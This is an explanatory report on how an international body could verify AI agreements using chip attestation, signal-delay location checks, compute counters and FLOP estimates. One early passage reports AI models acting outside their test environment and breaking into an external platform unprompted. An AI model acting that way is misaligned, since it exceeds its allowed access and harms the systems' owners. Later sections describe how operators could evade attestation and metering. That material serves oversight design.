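# Attested telemetry, compute metering and standard logs for international AI oversight

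## What an oversight body would need to know, and who would tell it

International oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking, on behalf of several states, whether the companies and governments that build advanced AI systems follow rules they have accepted. The *oversight body* is the international organisation, or group of states, that does the checking. The *operator* is the company or state that runs a computing site and whose conduct the oversight body checks. Much of what the oversight body knows could come from records: signed reports from computer chips, counts of how much computing the chips did, readings from cables and power supplies outside the chips, and logs of the tests that developers run on finished models.

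### Why the parties' word is not enough

A state that holds back its AI work while a rival secretly continues gives up an advantage and may be no safer. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each has reason to cheat whatever the other does. Reliable checking can make cooperation easier, because a state that can see its rival complying risks less by complying itself.

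Even a regulator with a detailed statute may have to rely on what a company chooses to publish. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had acted outside their test environment and, without instruction, broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on the EU's AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a corporate blog post. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, treats self-reporting as useful but no replacement for outside checks.

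MIRI's *Summary* says an oversight body would need to know three things: where the AI chips are, what they are doing, and what the resulting models can do. MIRI is a research institute that thinks powerful AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. The exact rule being enforced matters less than one might expect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cap on the size of training and a compulsory test for weapons knowledge pose much the same problem. In both cases, someone has to establish which models, data and code the operator used, and can then run the desired tests on them.

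Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent sources for the information an oversight body would need. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the cables between chips, and sensors for quantities such as power draw. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These human sources need little new technology, but how much they would detect is uncertain. The technical sources could eventually give stronger assurance, but Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to bypass them until research advances substantially.

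### Why computation comes first

An AI chip is a processor designed to do many simple multiplications and additions in parallel. *Training* a model means using these chips, often thousands of them for months, to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. *Inference* means running the finished model to produce answers. Most chips that do inference can also train, so a data center that serves customers this week could be training a new model next week.

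The most direct check would be to look inside a model and read off what it can do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges present techniques inadequate for proving such things to another party. Data and algorithms are poor handles too, since people copy and share them easily. Chips are physical objects, and the Board gives five reasons for starting with them:

- Frontier AI cannot do without them; the computation that goes into training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.
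- Large computing sites are hard to hide, because they need so much equipment and power.
- An authority can withhold chips from someone, which it cannot do with an idea.
- Computation is countable.
- The supply is concentrated: one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

Computation does not directly measure danger. MIRI calls training computation a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do. As algorithms improve, the same amount of computing yields a more capable model, so a threshold that catches the strongest systems today will miss equally strong ones later. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many small sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that this will lose little efficiency, and conclude that oversight must then cover small data centres as well as large ones. Baker and colleagues consider only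 uses of thousands of chips over several months, but they include large, scattered collections of chips among the things the oversight body must look for. The minimum scale that oversight should cover is therefore still undecided, and the choice is expensive. Even a perfectly verified limit may be the wrong one, and Baker and colleagues leave to separate analysis whether a technical rule achieves its political purpose.

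### Counting operations and fixing records

Compute is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A figure such as 10^25 FLOP (ten million billion billion operations) is a total, whereas a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the total is useful because it is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a single threshold can account for both.

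Almost every scheme for making such figures hard to falsify uses three tools from cryptography. The first is a *hash*, a short string of characters computed by a standard formula from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with a matching hash. An operator can therefore give inspectors the hash of tonight's job log and keep the log itself. If inspectors obtain the log a year later, they can recompute the hash and see whether anyone has altered a line.

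A hash that fixes a record's contents in this way, without revealing them, is a *cryptographic commitment*. If the contents are easy to guess, an outsider could hash every plausible value until one matches. To prevent this, the operator adds a long random number to the record before hashing it, and discloses that number only when it reveals the record.

A *digital signature* shows who issued a record. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. The signer uses the secret key to produce a signature for a particular file, and anyone can check that signature with the public key. Nobody can feasibly forge it without the secret key. A chip can also hold a secret key and use it to sign reports about itself.

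Commitments and signatures protect a record against later tampering, but an operator can sign a false log as easily as an accurate one. The oversight body therefore still needs an independent reason to believe what the log contains.

### What exists in December 2026

The EU has the most developed law. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate models on other grounds. The threshold still stood in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, but the Commission must amend it when technical progress makes that necessary.

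The developer supplies the compute figure. The Commission chose training computation partly because developers can estimate it fairly easily. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, and must supply their estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The duty can apply before training starts, because developers allocate computing for a large run well in advance, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains, and so can foresee whether they will reach the threshold.

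Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and evaluate them, and order corrective measures. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit of that size can question some of the developers' calculations but will have to take much of them on trust.

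The United States had its own reporting duty under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. The order required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' existence and location. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In June 2026 he ordered a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials finished the framework by 1 August, but that the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the text.

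On 29 September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding", with "four layers of controls and auditing". The deadlines followed in December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that some of the controls should stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected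 ways.

The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The larger gap for international oversight is that none of the dated commitments calls for measuring compute or reporting to anyone outside the United States.

People inside the industry have pressed for something stronger. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Basu calls the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, signed the September accord but described it as only "a start". His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories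 and a government power to block risky training, which a government could use only if it knew the training was under way.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board has described a reporting system that computer scientists were discussing. Developers would notify their own government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that rent out computing would confirm the notification before granting access. The Board considers this technically feasible. It found no consensus on checks built into hardware. Some experts estimated these would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought them impossible. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about the medium term, and judge that rules on data-centre computation can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

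### Declared and undeclared computation

A developer's figure can mislead because the operator reported something false or because it did something it never reported. Baker and colleagues base their whole framework on this distinction, and the evidence for each problem is different.

For *declared* computation, the oversight body can test the operator's claims. It checks that the operator produced the models and outputs in the way it described, and that the models have the properties the rules require, for instance that the reported results of a safety test are genuine. Even flawless reports on every declared job would not rule out *undeclared* computation. To do that, the oversight body has to show that the reported jobs account for all the use of the data centres it knows about, and that the operator has no other computing capacity, whether at a hidden site or in a large number of chips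 dispersed over many places.

A hypothetical site illustrates these tasks with numbers. Its operator has accepted a rule requiring it to notify the oversight body of any training run above 5 × 10^25 FLOP and submit the resulting model for evaluation. That threshold is five times the EU's and half that of the revoked US executive order.

| Feature of the example site | Value |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 25,000 |
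| Period of observation | 90 days (2,160 hours) |
| Chip time available | 54 million chip-hours |
| Top speed of each chip (assumed) | 10^15 FLOP per second |
| Most the site could compute in the period | about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Threshold for notification and evaluation | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Operator's declaration | one training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP; all other use is inference |

A *chip-hour* is one chip allocated for one hour, whether or not it is busy the whole time. The site's theoretical maximum in the table is 54 million chip-hours multiplied by 3,600 seconds per hour and by the top speed. Real jobs fall well short of this maximum, but a single run could cross the threshold with about a quarter of it.

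The declaration appears compliant, since its one training run stays below the threshold. To verify the declared uses, the oversight body would need to check that the run really took 2 × 10^25 FLOP and that the jobs labelled inference were inference. Subtracting the declared run from the maximum leaves about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times the threshold, so a mislabelled job could easily be large enough to require notification. To look for undeclared uses, the body would need to check that the listed jobs and explained idle time account for all 54 million chip-hours. It would also need to check earlier dates and other sites, because a run that began before the declared period or was shared with a second site could pass 5 × 10^25 FLOP while the part done at this site during the period stayed below it.

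## How a chip proves what it is and what software it runs

Before the oversight body can account for 54 million chip-hours at the example site, it has to know that the 25,000 chips on the operator's list exist and match their descriptions. Chip makers already sell a feature that helps, called *attestation*. It is a signed statement from a device about its identity and the software it has loaded, which a remote party can check. Companies built it for cloud customers, who wanted evidence that a rented machine was genuine before they sent it private data. That original purpose matters here because the operator under scrutiny owns the machines.

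NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, offers the most widely studied attestation system on its graphics processing units (GPUs). *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes how attestation works on the H100, a chip from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. The paper relies on patents, talks and experiments because NVIDIA publishes the source code of only one component. Two generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, have followed Hopper.

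### One attestation from start to finish

In an attestation, the chip produces evidence, a *verifier* checks it, and a *relying party* acts on the result. In an oversight scheme, the relying party would be the oversight body.

1. The verifier sends the chip a new random number, known as a nonce. The chip has to include this number in its report, so an operator cannot save a good report on Monday and submit it again on Friday.
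2. The chip assembles its measurements. A measurement here is the hash of one component, such as a security setting or a piece of firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs the chip. The H100's report holds 64 of these records. It also holds data identifying the version of the firmware and of the driver, the program through which the host computer controls the chip.
3. The chip signs the report. During manufacture NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into the chip, where nobody can change it. The chip does not use this key on the report itself. At start-up it derives a separate attestation key, and it uses the identity key to sign a certificate for that one. The attestation key then signs the report.
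4. The verifier checks the certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. A chain of five connects the chip's attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own stored copy of the root, since a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.
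5. The verifier compares the measurements with *reference values*, the hashes that NVIDIA publishes for approved versions of the firmware and driver. NVIDIA signs these lists too, and the verifier checks their signatures before using them. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in its expected state.
6. The verifier passes a signed result to the relying party.

Any such chain has to end in something the verifier accepts without further proof, which engineers call a *root of trust*. In NVIDIA's system, the root of trust consists of the identity key, the unchangeable code that runs when the chip starts, and the root certificate.

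A customer can run the verifier on its own machine or use NVIDIA's cloud service, which returns the result as a signed token. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in that token, now in version 3.0. The values below come from Intel's (2026) sample result for Blackwell chips.

| Field | What it records | Value in Intel's sample |
|---|---|---|
| eat_nonce | The random number for this attestation | A 64-character string |
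| ueid | The chip's unique identifier | A 48-digit number |
| hwmodel | The hardware model | GB100 |
| x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version | The driver version | 590.48.01 |
| x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version | The version of the start-up firmware | 97.00.D9.00.35 |
| measres | Whether the measurements match the reference values | success |
| secboot | Whether secure boot is on, so that the chip loads only signed firmware | true |
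| dbgstat | Whether the chip's debugging facilities are on | disabled |
| x-nvidia-overall-att-result | The overall result | true |

Further fields record when each certificate expires, whether it is still valid and, if NVIDIA has revoked it, why. Secure boot guarantees that firmware came from NVIDIA, but as Gu and colleagues point out, genuine firmware can still have a known security hole. NVIDIA can make a chip with outdated firmware fail its next check by revoking a certificate or changing the reference values.

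The oversight body would have to choose the nonce itself, or at least check it. If it accepted whatever token the operator forwarded, it could not tell a new result from an old one.

### The host processor's part

A host processor (CPU) loads the GPU's program, supplies its data and sends it commands, so evidence about the GPU covers only part of the machine. Cloud companies sell wider protection through a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's owner and can attest to what it runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) breaks this protection into three properties: the hardware encrypts memory with keys that the host's own software never holds, detects tampering with that memory, and signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch.

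Intel's processors provide these properties for a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that runs inside a physical one. NVIDIA's chips have a protected mode that extends the boundary to the GPU and encrypts traffic between the GPU and the virtual machine. Because the GPU depends on the host for this, Intel warns that attesting the GPU alone does not give a complete protected environment, and recommends a combined attestation.

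In the combined version, Intel's software collects evidence from the CPU and the GPU separately. Intel's verification service checks the CPU evidence and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service. Intel's service then checks the signature on NVIDIA's answer and includes that answer in its own signed token. One request can cover up to eight GPUs, so the example site would need 3,125 requests to cover every GPU once.

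NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a free service, already monitors and attests GPUs for their owners. A small program, or agent, on each server sends out *telemetry*, measurements that a machine transmits about its own state and activity, including power draw, temperature and utilisation. NVIDIA also attests each supported chip daily or on demand and shows the owner a pass or a fail. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The number it attests may be lower, because it monitors Hopper chips but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

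The integrity evidence deserves more trust than the utilisation and power figures. NVIDIA says the chip signs the integrity evidence, but it describes no such signature for the other figures, which come through an agent on the owner's server. An owner could try to alter those figures before they leave the site.

### What a passing report leaves open

If every chip at the example site passed every day for 90 days, the oversight body would have good evidence that the site holds 25,000 genuine chips of a known model, running approved firmware with debugging switched off. It would not know what the chips had computed, because training and inference use the same driver and no field in version 3.0 records the AI model, dataset, job or number of operations. The fields would look the same if the operator had mislabelled a large training run as inference.

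The reports also cover only enrolled chips. A chip in an unlisted building sends no reports, and the other chips' reports don't show that it is missing. Even for an enrolled chip, a daily check shows its state at only one moment of the day.

The oversight body would need the CPU's part of the attestation to tie a report to a *workload*, the job that the chips are running. The CPU signs a hash of the software loaded at launch. If the operator packages its training program into that software, the hash identifies the program once somebody has reviewed the source code and confirmed that it produces the same hash. Reviewers would have to repeat this whenever the operator changed its code, which an AI developer could do several times a day.

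Operators could avoid much of that work by starting from a small, stable loader that fetches the training code. The launch measurement would then cover only the loader, so the loader would have to hash whatever it fetched, including the code, the settings and the model's starting parameters, and have the CPU sign those hashes as well. Reviewers would need to examine the loader closely, but only once per version.

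A similar method works for a log. A protected virtual machine can have the CPU include a short value it supplies in the signed report. If the training program supplies the hash of its log, the report becomes a signed commitment to that log and identifies the program and machine that made it. Evaluation software could do the same with test results. The commitment does not show that the program recorded everything.

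Operation counters are harder to attach to the report. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's protected mode turns off the detailed tracing that engineers use to see what a GPU is doing, because the traces could leak the data that the mode protects. NVIDIA restricts fine-grained timers for the same reason. A signed count would therefore need a new field in the report and firmware that released a total without exposing the details behind it.

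Someone must also check that the attested CPU is controlling the attested GPU. Otherwise, an operator could pass the verifier's challenge to a compliant machine elsewhere and return that machine's report. The protected mode helps because the CPU and GPU agree on secret keys for their connection, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation succeeds. This check is manageable with two components but harder with the thousands used in a large training run.

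### From one chip to a rack, and then to a cluster

NVIDIA's protected mode can now cover several GPUs at once, so accounts from 2025 understate what the hardware can do. When Gu and colleagues wrote, NVIDIA had disabled this on Hopper GPUs, and protection covered only a single chip. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested a newer server with eight Blackwell B300 chips. The server's owner can divide the chips into protected groups of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang ran programs on groups of two and started groups of four, but a software fault stopped them from testing computation on all eight. Asad and Grunseid ran protected training on eight chips of a related model, the B200.

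Inside a server, switches carry traffic between the GPUs, and software on the host decides where that traffic can go. Yin and Wang found that a tenant can verify each GPU and see whether the connections are healthy, but can't verify the software that configured the switches or the routing tables it wrote. An oversight body would therefore have to take the owner's word for which chips are working together, which it needs to know to apply a FLOP threshold.

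NVIDIA says the protected mode of its Vera Rubin NVL72 covers all 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in the rack. VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to protect CPUs, GPUs and the links between them across a whole rack. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the platform has since gone into production.

The example site would fill about 350 such racks. NVIDIA and a Japanese partner have announced a Vera Rubin site of similar size, with 27,500 GPUs. There is less evidence on how well attestation works at that scale. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, presented the company's method for extending protection across several machines at a conference in June. They also listed problems the industry had yet to solve: manufacturers implement attestation inconsistently, the standards for judging the results have gaps, and it is difficult to bind separate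 parts into one trusted system so that nobody can relay a report or substitute a component. A treaty would need the last problem solved, because the oversight body has to know whether 10,000 signed reports describe one training run or fifty small jobs.

The loss of speed is moderate. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10 to 13% for training on eight chips, and traced all of it to encrypting the traffic between them. The arithmetic runs at almost full speed. For inference they found losses of 1 to 3% with well-chosen settings, but 30 to 40% with some standard software. Yin and Wang recorded losses of 13 to 27% for several inference workloads, and recovered more than half of one such loss by changing a single setting. Neither team measured training across many servers, where encrypting traffic might slow the work more. Losing a tenth of a large cluster's output would cost its operator a great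 deal of money.

### Location by signal delay

Attestation can also support a claim about where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip returns a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no farther away than light travels in half the round-trip time. A round trip of one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres of the server. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

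An operator can make a chip look more distant than it is by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer, because the signal cannot arrive early. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a fast reply lets officials rule out that the chip is farther away than its intended buyer. A slow reply could mean a distant chip or a congested network. Satellite positioning is no substitute, because the signals are too weak inside a data centre and easy to fake. The delay test needs the chip's signature, because without it any computer near the server could answer in the chip's place.

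Most of the work on this method concerns smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and its officials want to know whether chips have stayed with the approved buyer. In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

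*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is a more recent and less favorable assessment. CSET judges that the United States could deploy location checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It compared the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and preferred signal-delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It expects these checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it also finds significant shortcomings that it thinks have received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports two of them. CSET thinks the method can be accurate to about 20 miles at best, and the method cannot show who is using a chip, which matters when customers rent chips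 from another country.

A location check accurate to 20 miles may be enough to catch a chip that has crossed a border. It is much less useful for the example site, where the operator could move 5,000 chips to an undeclared building across town and each would still pass. Light takes only about 0.2 milliseconds to travel 20 miles and back, so small variations in network delay are enough to make the location estimate less precise.

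American lawmakers have nonetheless proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require a mechanism for tracking advanced chips. In November 2026, it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately agreed they could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing.

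On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips. NVIDIA will also keep inspecting customers' sites. Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA did not give a start date, list the chip models covered or say what happens to a company that refuses. By the end of 2026, a private firm had therefore committed to running something close to an international chip register in support of one country's export controls.

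### Who holds the keys

Nearly every step of a GPU attestation depends on NVIDIA, which puts the identity key in the chip, owns the root certificate, decides which certificates to revoke and publishes the reference values. Intel has the same role for the CPU. Intel also lets customers check GPU evidence with a local verifier instead of NVIDIA's online service, but that verifier still gets its reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA.

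An American regulator may be comfortable with this, but a rival state has reason not to be. Anyone who controls the secret half of the root key could certify a device that is not a genuine chip, or approve firmware that does something other than its published purpose. A government could compel a company on its territory to do either. Washington would have the same reason to distrust the certificates it would have to accept for chips designed in China.

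The checking process also leaks information. According to NVIDIA's privacy notice, its attestation service collects IP addresses and data that uniquely identify each GPU. If a state's operators used the service, they would give an American company a current list of many of the state's AI chips, with clues to their location. NVIDIA also provides location data for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls.

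Buyers also worry that a chip able to report on itself might accept commands. NVIDIA has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In *The Chip Security Act*, a page supporting the bill of that name, the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund answers that the text does not require any mechanism that would limit what a chip can do. This may reassure American buyers, but a foreign ministry would want to examine the firmware. Gu and colleagues found so little public documentation that they could not determine which of two processors inside the GPU signs the attestation report.

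Several changes would reduce the dependence on one company. The oversight body could keep its own copies of the root certificates and reference values, and accept new firmware only after engineers from both sides had reviewed it. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers for location checks, to avoid conflicts of interest, and a treaty could have a third party run the verifier for the same reason. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes proposals for a separate monitoring processor, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, with an open-source design for its root of trust. Both states could study such a design, but they would still need a way to confirm that the factory had followed it.

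### When the owner is the adversary

New keys would not change which attacks the hardware was built to withstand. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's protected mode assumes that a tenant rents a machine from a cloud company, where a dishonest administrator controls the host software, can change the GPU's settings and can tap the connection between CPU and GPU. The tenant wants to keep its data private and prevent tampering with its computation. It runs the verifier inside its own protected virtual machine and sends no data if the check fails.

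At the example site, the tenant and the host are the same party, so the operator has no need to hide its training data from itself and no reason to stop work when an attestation fails. It can switch protected mode off, run the job, and switch the mode back on before the next daily check. The oversight body needs the hardware to guarantee that the operator can't misreport its own computation, which is different from protecting a customer's privacy.

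The commercial design does not try to stop an administrator from shutting a machine down, since a cloud company can always do that to its customers. Under a treaty, however, not reporting may be the most convenient way to evade the rules. Chips fail and servers go offline for repairs, so in a fleet of 25,000 some will fail to report on any given day. The rules would have to set how many may go unreported, for how long, and what evidence the operator must then supply.

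The owner's greatest advantage is physical possession of the chip. Researchers with physical access to machines have extracted attestation keys. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope for its protections. That position is defensible when the machine sits in a guarded building whose owner has a reputation to protect, but it is much weaker when the owner is the suspect, has the machine for years and may have the help of a government's laboratories. With an extracted key, an operator could sign false reports about what a chip was doing or where it was, and the certificates would pass verification until NVIDIA learned of the theft and revoked them.

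*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying a GPU by small physical differences in its hardware, so that a copied key would not be enough to impersonate it. The prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Nobody has shown that the method would work across tens of thousands of chips, or against an owner trying to defeat it.

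Ansari distinguishes between commercial firms, well-resourced groups and nation states as adversaries, and argues that treaty hardware should aim to be tamper-evident. A chip doesn't have to resist a determined state forever if tampering leaves marks that an inspector can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals on nuclear material in the same way. This seems the right standard, but it means that attestation can't be entirely remote. Someone has to visit the example site periodically, pick racks at random, and compare the seals and the chips in them with the identifiers in the signed reports.

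## Counting computation: from chip-hours to operations

The rule at the example site sets its threshold in FLOP, but attestation doesn't count operations, and data centres can most easily report chip-hours. To convert chip-hours into FLOP, the oversight body needs the chips' top speed and the share of it that they achieved, known as *utilisation*. It also has to decide which jobs belong to the model in question, because developers run many experiments and train many auxiliary models alongside each model they release.

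### Records that cloud companies already keep

Cloud companies charge for chip time, so they already record it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) used privacy policies and interviews to establish what these companies collect. Their billing systems record the type and number of chips each customer reserved, and for how long. Customers would find it hard to alter these records, because the cloud company keeps them. Cloud companies also monitor power draw and network traffic in their clusters, and some record how busy each chip is. They do not normally inspect customers' code or data.

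Multiplying the chip time by the chips' top speed and an assumed utilisation gives what Heim and colleagues call a theoretical compute budget. This is a rough ceiling on the computation used by any single job, since the customer may have divided the time among several jobs or left some chips idle.

Ansari rates billing records as deployable today and well suited to domestic regulation, but of limited use for a treaty. Each company's records cover only its own customers, and a developer that runs its own chips, like the operator of the example site, receives no bill. The operator's nearest equivalent is the log of its scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, and the operator controls that program. If it rented the chips from an unrelated company, it could falsify the record only with that company's agreement.

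### Counters inside the chip

AI chips also contain performance counters, small circuits that count events such as instructions carried out and data moved. Engineers use them to find out why a program is slow. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA used two readings from its chips to measure utilisation across large fleets without changing any training code.

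The first reading is the share of clock cycles in which the chip's tensor cores were working. Tensor cores are circuits that multiply matrices, or grids of numbers, and this multiplication makes up almost all the arithmetic in a modern AI model. The second reading is the clock speed, which the chip lowers when it runs hot or draws too much power. Together they give:

utilisation ≈ share of cycles with tensor cores busy × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

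A chip whose tensor cores are busy half the time, at 80% of the maximum clock speed, therefore has a utilisation of 40%.

Pedersen and colleagues tested the method on 3,500 matrix multiplications. Chips process matrices in blocks of a fixed size and fill incomplete blocks with zeros, so they do slightly more arithmetic than the program requires. After they corrected for this padding, at least 95% of the estimates for every chip and number format fell within two percentage points of the true figure.

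The counters also revealed mistakes in the figures that training software reports. One job on 288 chips reported a utilisation of 54%, but the counters showed 26%. The software had assumed that part of the model was four times as wide as it was, and so had counted about three times too many operations. Another job reported 26% when the counters showed 34%, because the software had left out calculations that the chips performed twice. An honest operator could therefore greatly overstate or understate its computation without knowing it.

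The main obstacle to using these counters for a treaty is tampering rather than accuracy. Ansari points out that they were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces, which makes them the weakest of the proposed on-chip meters against a determined cheat. The readings would also reach the oversight body through the operator's own software, as Fleet Intelligence's utilisation figures do. Ansari still considers the counters the cheapest way to start, since the circuits already exist, and recommends them for domestic rules where companies cooperate.

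### A sealed guarantee processor

A more ambitious meter is the separate monitoring processor mentioned earlier, which would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls it a guarantee processor and the whole design FlexHEG. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could also read part of the chip's internal state. It could count operations, sign the total and encrypt it for the intended recipient. Its firmware could also enforce rules, for example by attaching conditions to any model trained with more than a set number of FLOP.

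*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) keeps the processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties can design and manufacture them, which would suit rival states. The processor would need reliable access to the AI chip's measurements and enough speed to process them. It would also have to withstand an attacker who got through the enclosure. Designers could make such an attack harder by placing the processor next to tamper sensors or fragile parts. In the version Ansari describes, a break-in would cause the device to erase its secret keys and perhaps to disable itself permanently by blowing tiny fuses.

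The main weakness of this design is its reliance on a single component, the guarantee processor. An attacker who compromised it could falsify every count it signed. Ansari also notes that no published work has addressed how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through another processor.

A rival design would spread thousands of small security blocks across the AI chip itself. Each block would hold a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about half a percent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one, but the blocks would have no protective enclosure. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against attacks that read secrets from a circuit's power use.

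Nobody has fabricated either design or tested it against physical attack. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours the idea, describes FlexHEGs as "conceptual hardware modules". Ansari says all on-chip metering still needs research and development, and cites an estimate that developing it would take 18 months to four years and widespread adoption another four years. On that estimate, if chip makers started now, most chips would have such a meter by some point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can impose a meter most easily while chip production is concentrated, and Ansari thinks that concentration could end by about 2032 or last until about 2036.

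Ansari finds more broadly that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering, are the least mature. For the next several years, the oversight body would have to work from allocation logs and from counters it could not fully trust.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

With those records, the oversight body can estimate a run's computation from the hardware or from the model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, set out both methods. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

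total FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Suppose the allocation log at the example site shows that one training job held 20,000 of the 25,000 chips for all 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds. With a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40%, the calculation is:

20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The other method needs no information about the chips:

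total FLOP = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To process one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. If the job trained a model of 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the result is:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

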